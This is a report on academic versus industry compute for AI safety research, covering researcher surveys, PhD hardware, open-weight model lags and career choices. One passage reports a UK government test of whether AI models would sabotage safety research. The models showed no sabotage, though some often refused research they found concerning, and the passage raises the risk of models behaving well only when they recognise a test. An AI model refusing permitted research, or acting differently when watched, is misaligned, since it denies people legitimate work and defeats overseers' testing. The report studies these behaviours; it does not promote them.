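Harvard alone has planned to buy about $25 million of computing. NAIRR's operations center will receive $7 million a year to serve the whole country, none of it for chips. AIRR's first £250 million was more than ten times Harvard's figure. A rich university can therefore do a lot for its own researchers, but a national programme can also help researchers at universities without such budgets.

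Neither Harvard's purchase nor Isambard-AI comes close to what the leading companies have. The hardware of xAI's Colossus cost about 280 times as much as Harvard's planned purchase. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, and *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, puts the power draw of a single frontier training cluster at 25 to 35 times that.

The compute divide doesn't matter much for most research on existing models. UKRI's call offers each project up to 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about four fifths of what Meta used to train Llama 2-70B, and on newer chips. The typical paper needs far less. But the award includes no money for staff, and many academics would rather have a grant than computing time. It also can't give researchers access to models that developers keep private.

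### Outside assessors inside the companies

Since the study appeared, specialist organisations have had the closest access to private models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

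OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements combine structured access with third-party auditing and go further than the study's proposal for a task force. None of the assessors is a university, which fits the study's prediction that academia would play a smaller part in examining powerful models, at least where the work requires access from inside a company. But the arrangements are evidence against a general fall in scrutiny, because outsiders at two leading developers can now examine things that no academic could have seen through an API.

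The embedded assessors are less independent than a tenured academic, who can criticise a company and keep the job, because they work under an agreement that the company may decline to renew. Publication rights reduce this problem but don't remove it. Two companies also can't represent the whole industry, and both chose to enter these arrangements.

Government testing has also grown, which weakens the study's point that public authorities understand little about AI. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the AI Security Institute tested four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5. It used them as research assistants in simulations of an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It found no attempts at sabotage, though two models often refused to join research they considered inappropriate or concerning. The institute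 warns that a model might behave well because it recognises a test, or might sabotage work only when it is confident of not being caught.

The institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer cooperates. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an analysis of AI governance, notes that when a company refuses access before release, no UK rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. Readers therefore can't tell from published evaluations how many models went without outside testing.

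## Surveys of researchers and the implications for academic safety careers

Two surveys asked researchers whether they feel held back by a lack of compute, something that counts of models and papers don't show. The larger survey is the best evidence against the idea that compute is what universities need most.

### The Georgetown survey

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita et al., 2024) reports a survey of AI researchers in the United States, conducted mostly in June 2022 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. CSET's contact list of about 31,000 people combined authors from 20 leading AI conferences and journals with people in AI jobs found through LinkedIn. 410 people completed the survey and 123 answered part of it, together less than 2% of the list. Two thirds of the complete responses came from academics and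 29% from industry.

Asked about their most significant project of the past five years, 90% of respondents rated talent as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. Most people would call skill important to their best work, so the question about budgets is more informative. If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers or programmers, and about a fifth would first buy compute.

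Over the previous two years, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute. But 43% had never rejected a project for that reason, and respondents rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people.

Academics reported spending less than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project but using a similar number of GPU-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran). Spending is a poor measure of compute use because 82% of academics used their institution's own machines, which may cost them nothing. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to report that their compute needs had grown faster than their access, but they were no more worried that a lack of compute would limit their contributions over the next decade.

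How worried people were depended more on how much compute they used. Heavy users, especially those in academia, were the most concerned, and heavy users were more likely to see compute as an important reason to leave a university. Most academics did not see compute as a major reason to leave, according to CSET's own report on the survey.

Gelles and colleagues argued that programmes such as NAIRR could widen the gap between heavy users of compute and everyone else, because heavy users have the strongest reason to apply when free compute is offered to all researchers. US national computing time is concentrated at research-intensive universities, which fits this concern. More respondents thought government grants would be useful to them (325) than government compute (268). One wrote that government is "generally bad at predicting what resources will be needed".

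The objection is a strong argument against free compute as a way to make AI research more equal. It matters less for the targeted compute that Besiroglu and colleagues recommended, since researchers who study large models are the most likely to run short of compute.

### Similar GPU-hours and a fivefold hardware gap

Similar GPU-hours seem to conflict with the NeurIPS comparison, in which industry teams had about five times as much hardware. Chip quality may explain much of the difference, as Gelles and colleagues acknowledge. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) estimated that training the same language model takes 77 days on four RTX 3090s, which are gaming chips, and 18 days on four A100s, which are made for data centres. An A100 therefore does about four times as much work per hour. If academics mostly used RTX 3090s and companies mostly used A100s, equal GPU-hours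 would still leave a gap in computing power almost as large as the one at NeurIPS.

The two comparisons also treat extreme cases differently. Very large clusters pull up the NeurIPS average. The Georgetown survey grouped answers into bands, and the top band covered everything above 500,000 GPU-hours, so Meta's 1.72 million GPU-hours for Llama 2-70B would count the same as a project a third of the size. The survey describes typical researchers well, but it can't show how far ahead the leaders are.

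Gelles and Kinoshita think the lack of worry arises because academics with little compute have already settled into projects that need little, according to their interview with AIhub, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024). If so, the survey can't distinguish researchers who prefer such projects from those who lack the compute for others any better than published papers can. Someone who left for a company to get more compute would count as an industry researcher, if the survey reached them at all.

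The survey is also old. It took place five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and large language models have since become central to much more AI research. A new survey would probably find more heavy users of compute, and therefore more concern. Still, the survey is good evidence that in 2022 most academics could do the research they had chosen.

### What hardware a PhD student can expect

Khandelwal and colleagues asked academics what compute they could use for their own projects. In April 2024, 50 researchers, about 60% of them PhD students, responded from 35 institutions in several countries. The sample is small, and it is probably not representative because the team recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels.

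The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or eight to 16 for days. Cloud computing rarely added to this, since 85% had no budget for it. Networking was also a limit, as 41% said their institution's cluster couldn't run one job across several machines. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for GPUs.

The paper also estimates what such hardware can train, using models that include Pythia, a family of open language models. These are its best times on four A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, in a machine that cost about $85,000:

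| Parameters | Days to train |
|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 |
| 410 million | 12 |
| 1 billion | 18 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 |

Pythia's developers trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs in three days, or 192 GPU-days. Four GPUs can train it in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. The reduction came from better software and a search for the fastest combination of settings. With default settings, the same four GPUs would take 41 days.

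The 18-day estimate is probably optimistic. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps and extrapolated to the full run. Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so by the 6ND rule this model needed about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. That would take four A100s about 17 days at their full advertised speed, which real training runs don't reach. A student should plan for somewhere between 18 and 41 days.

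Even so, a patient student could train a model of this size several times during a PhD. A 6.9-billion-parameter model would occupy the machine for almost half a year, and a controlled experiment needs at least two runs. Only 17% of respondents trained models from scratch on general data, and all of those models had fewer than a billion parameters. By comparison, 70–80% used their GPUs for tasks such as adapting or running existing models, or training small ones.

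### Which safety research fits that hardware

Neither survey asked about AI safety, so their implications for safety careers have to be inferred. The main distinction is whether a project needs chips, access to a model's internals, or a company's cooperation.

| Safety work | What it needs | Can a student with four A100s do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Almost no compute | Yes |
| Designing evaluations | Query access to models, and money for it | Yes |
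| Interpretability on mid-sized open-weight models | Enough memory to hold the model | Yes |
| Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) | More memory than running the model | Yes, for smaller models |
| Experiments that train a model from scratch | Weeks of uninterrupted GPU time | Up to about 1 billion parameters |
| Work on the largest open-weight models | Over a terabyte of GPU memory | Only with a larger or shared machine |
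| Experiments on frontier training or unreleased models | A developer's permission | No |

More hardware would help with every row of the table except the last. Students could train their own models to study how bad behaviour develops during training, but they would have to guess whether the results carry over to models thousands of times larger.

### How far behind open-weight models are

How closely open-weight models resemble the best closed ones matters to students who depend on open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a closed model had first reached the open model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's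 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

New open-weight models are about as capable as the best commercial models of three months earlier, and most research papers take longer than that to write and publish. Students can therefore work on models that are only slightly behind the best available. This makes academic research on interpretability and fine-tuning much more relevant than it would be if universities had only the models they could train themselves.

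Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to a test they can see. All these figures compare released models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

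Size is a bigger problem for students than the lag. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the model at 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so just holding them would need at least 18 A100s. A student with four A100s has 320 gigabytes of memory. Hardly any PhD student can run the leading open-weight model on the hardware Khandelwal and colleagues describe, even though anyone can download it.

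The models students can run are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fit on one gaming GPU matched the frontier of six to 12 months earlier, and warned that the practical lag might be longer because small models are more often tuned to particular tests. Four A100s can hold much larger models than one gaming GPU, so six to 12 months is a reasonable guess for a typical lab. Shared facilities such as the National Deep Inference Fabric can shorten the lag for projects they accept.

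The lag may not stay short for the three to seven years that a PhD can take, because companies can stop releasing their best models at any time. A student whose methods also work on older or smaller models would lose less if that happened.

### Comparing employers

Company labs offer the most access. Their safety researchers can work on unreleased models, use far more compute and get help from engineers who run large training jobs every day, and they earn much more than PhD students. But the company influences what they study and decides what they may publish. Many of the researchers also own shares in the company, which gives them a financial reason to believe its products are safe.

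Universities offer the most freedom to publish criticism, but PhD students have less of it than tenured professors because they depend on a supervisor's approval and often on a grant for a particular topic. Engineering help is also scarce. Since the Georgetown respondents put hiring well ahead of compute, a lab with one good research engineer and eight GPUs may be a better place to work than one with 30 GPUs and nobody to maintain them.

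Government institutes and nonprofit evaluators fall between industry and academia. They have no models to sell, and some, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, can study unreleased models if the developer agrees. They are probably the best places for someone who mainly wants to scrutinize the newest models from outside, but they employ few people compared with universities.

The right choice therefore depends on the research question. Someone who wants to know how safety problems arise in frontier training should try to join a company. Someone working on theory, or on methods that apply to any open-weight model, loses little access at a university and has more time to think. Independence matters most for research whose results might embarrass a developer, and academics can do that research on open-weight models without anyone's permission.

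### Advice from people in the field

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who quit a German PhD in technical AI safety, argues that academics have too little compute and too little access to closed models. Its other complaints, which are unrelated to hardware, are that outsiders don't know which problems are urgent inside the companies, that feedback takes months, and that several years is a long commitment if AI is advancing quickly. The essay also gives its author's impression, unsupported by measurement, that most academic papers have no effect on the world.

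The essay still recommends a PhD to some people, including those who want to develop judgement about research ideas or can't get a safety job. One commenter calls compute a "medium-sized deal" because academics can often test an idea on a small model, but someone with a larger budget then has to take it up. The same commenter regularly dropped ideas for lack of compute. Another objects that a PhD is the easiest research funding to get for people who don't already have one, and that students can join fellowships and training programmes during the degree.

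Adam Gleave (2024) argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that the alternatives to a PhD are usually much worse at training people to lead research. He doesn't recommend a PhD for most roles, and thinks people who want to be strong contributors to empirical research should join a good team as engineers. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, from late 2024, argues that a PhD is often better than independent research and a useful fallback in a competitive job market.

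More recent advice is similar. *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?* recommends a PhD for problems that don't need frontier-scale training, such as evaluation and interpretability. Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in 2025 that students should treat a PhD as a place to learn and leave if something better comes up. That would reduce the risk of a long commitment, though leaving is easier for someone with Nanda's reputation than for a student whose visa depends on enrolment.

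The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, and mainly about how much a student learns in a PhD and how much influence academic work has. A good test of influence would compare how often developers adopt safety methods from universities and from company teams of similar size, but such data seem to be lacking. For now, the advice rests largely on personal experience, much of it from people who did well on the path they recommend.

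### Questions for a prospective supervisor

Conditions vary so much between labs that a survey average is a poor guide to any one of them. An applicant can ask:

- How many GPUs can one student use at once, of what type, and for how many days?
- How long is the wait before a conference deadline?
- Can a single job use several machines?
- Is there money for cloud computing or for querying commercial models, and who approves it?
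- Has the group obtained public compute, or special access to a company's models? What did it have to agree to about publication?
- Who maintains the cluster, and can students get help from a research engineer?
- Does any funding come from a company whose models the group tests?
- Does a grant fix the student's topic?
- Can students spend time at a company, a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, and can they publish what they do there?
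- Which projects has the group dropped in the past two years because it lacked compute or access?

Current and former students should get the same questions, especially the last one.
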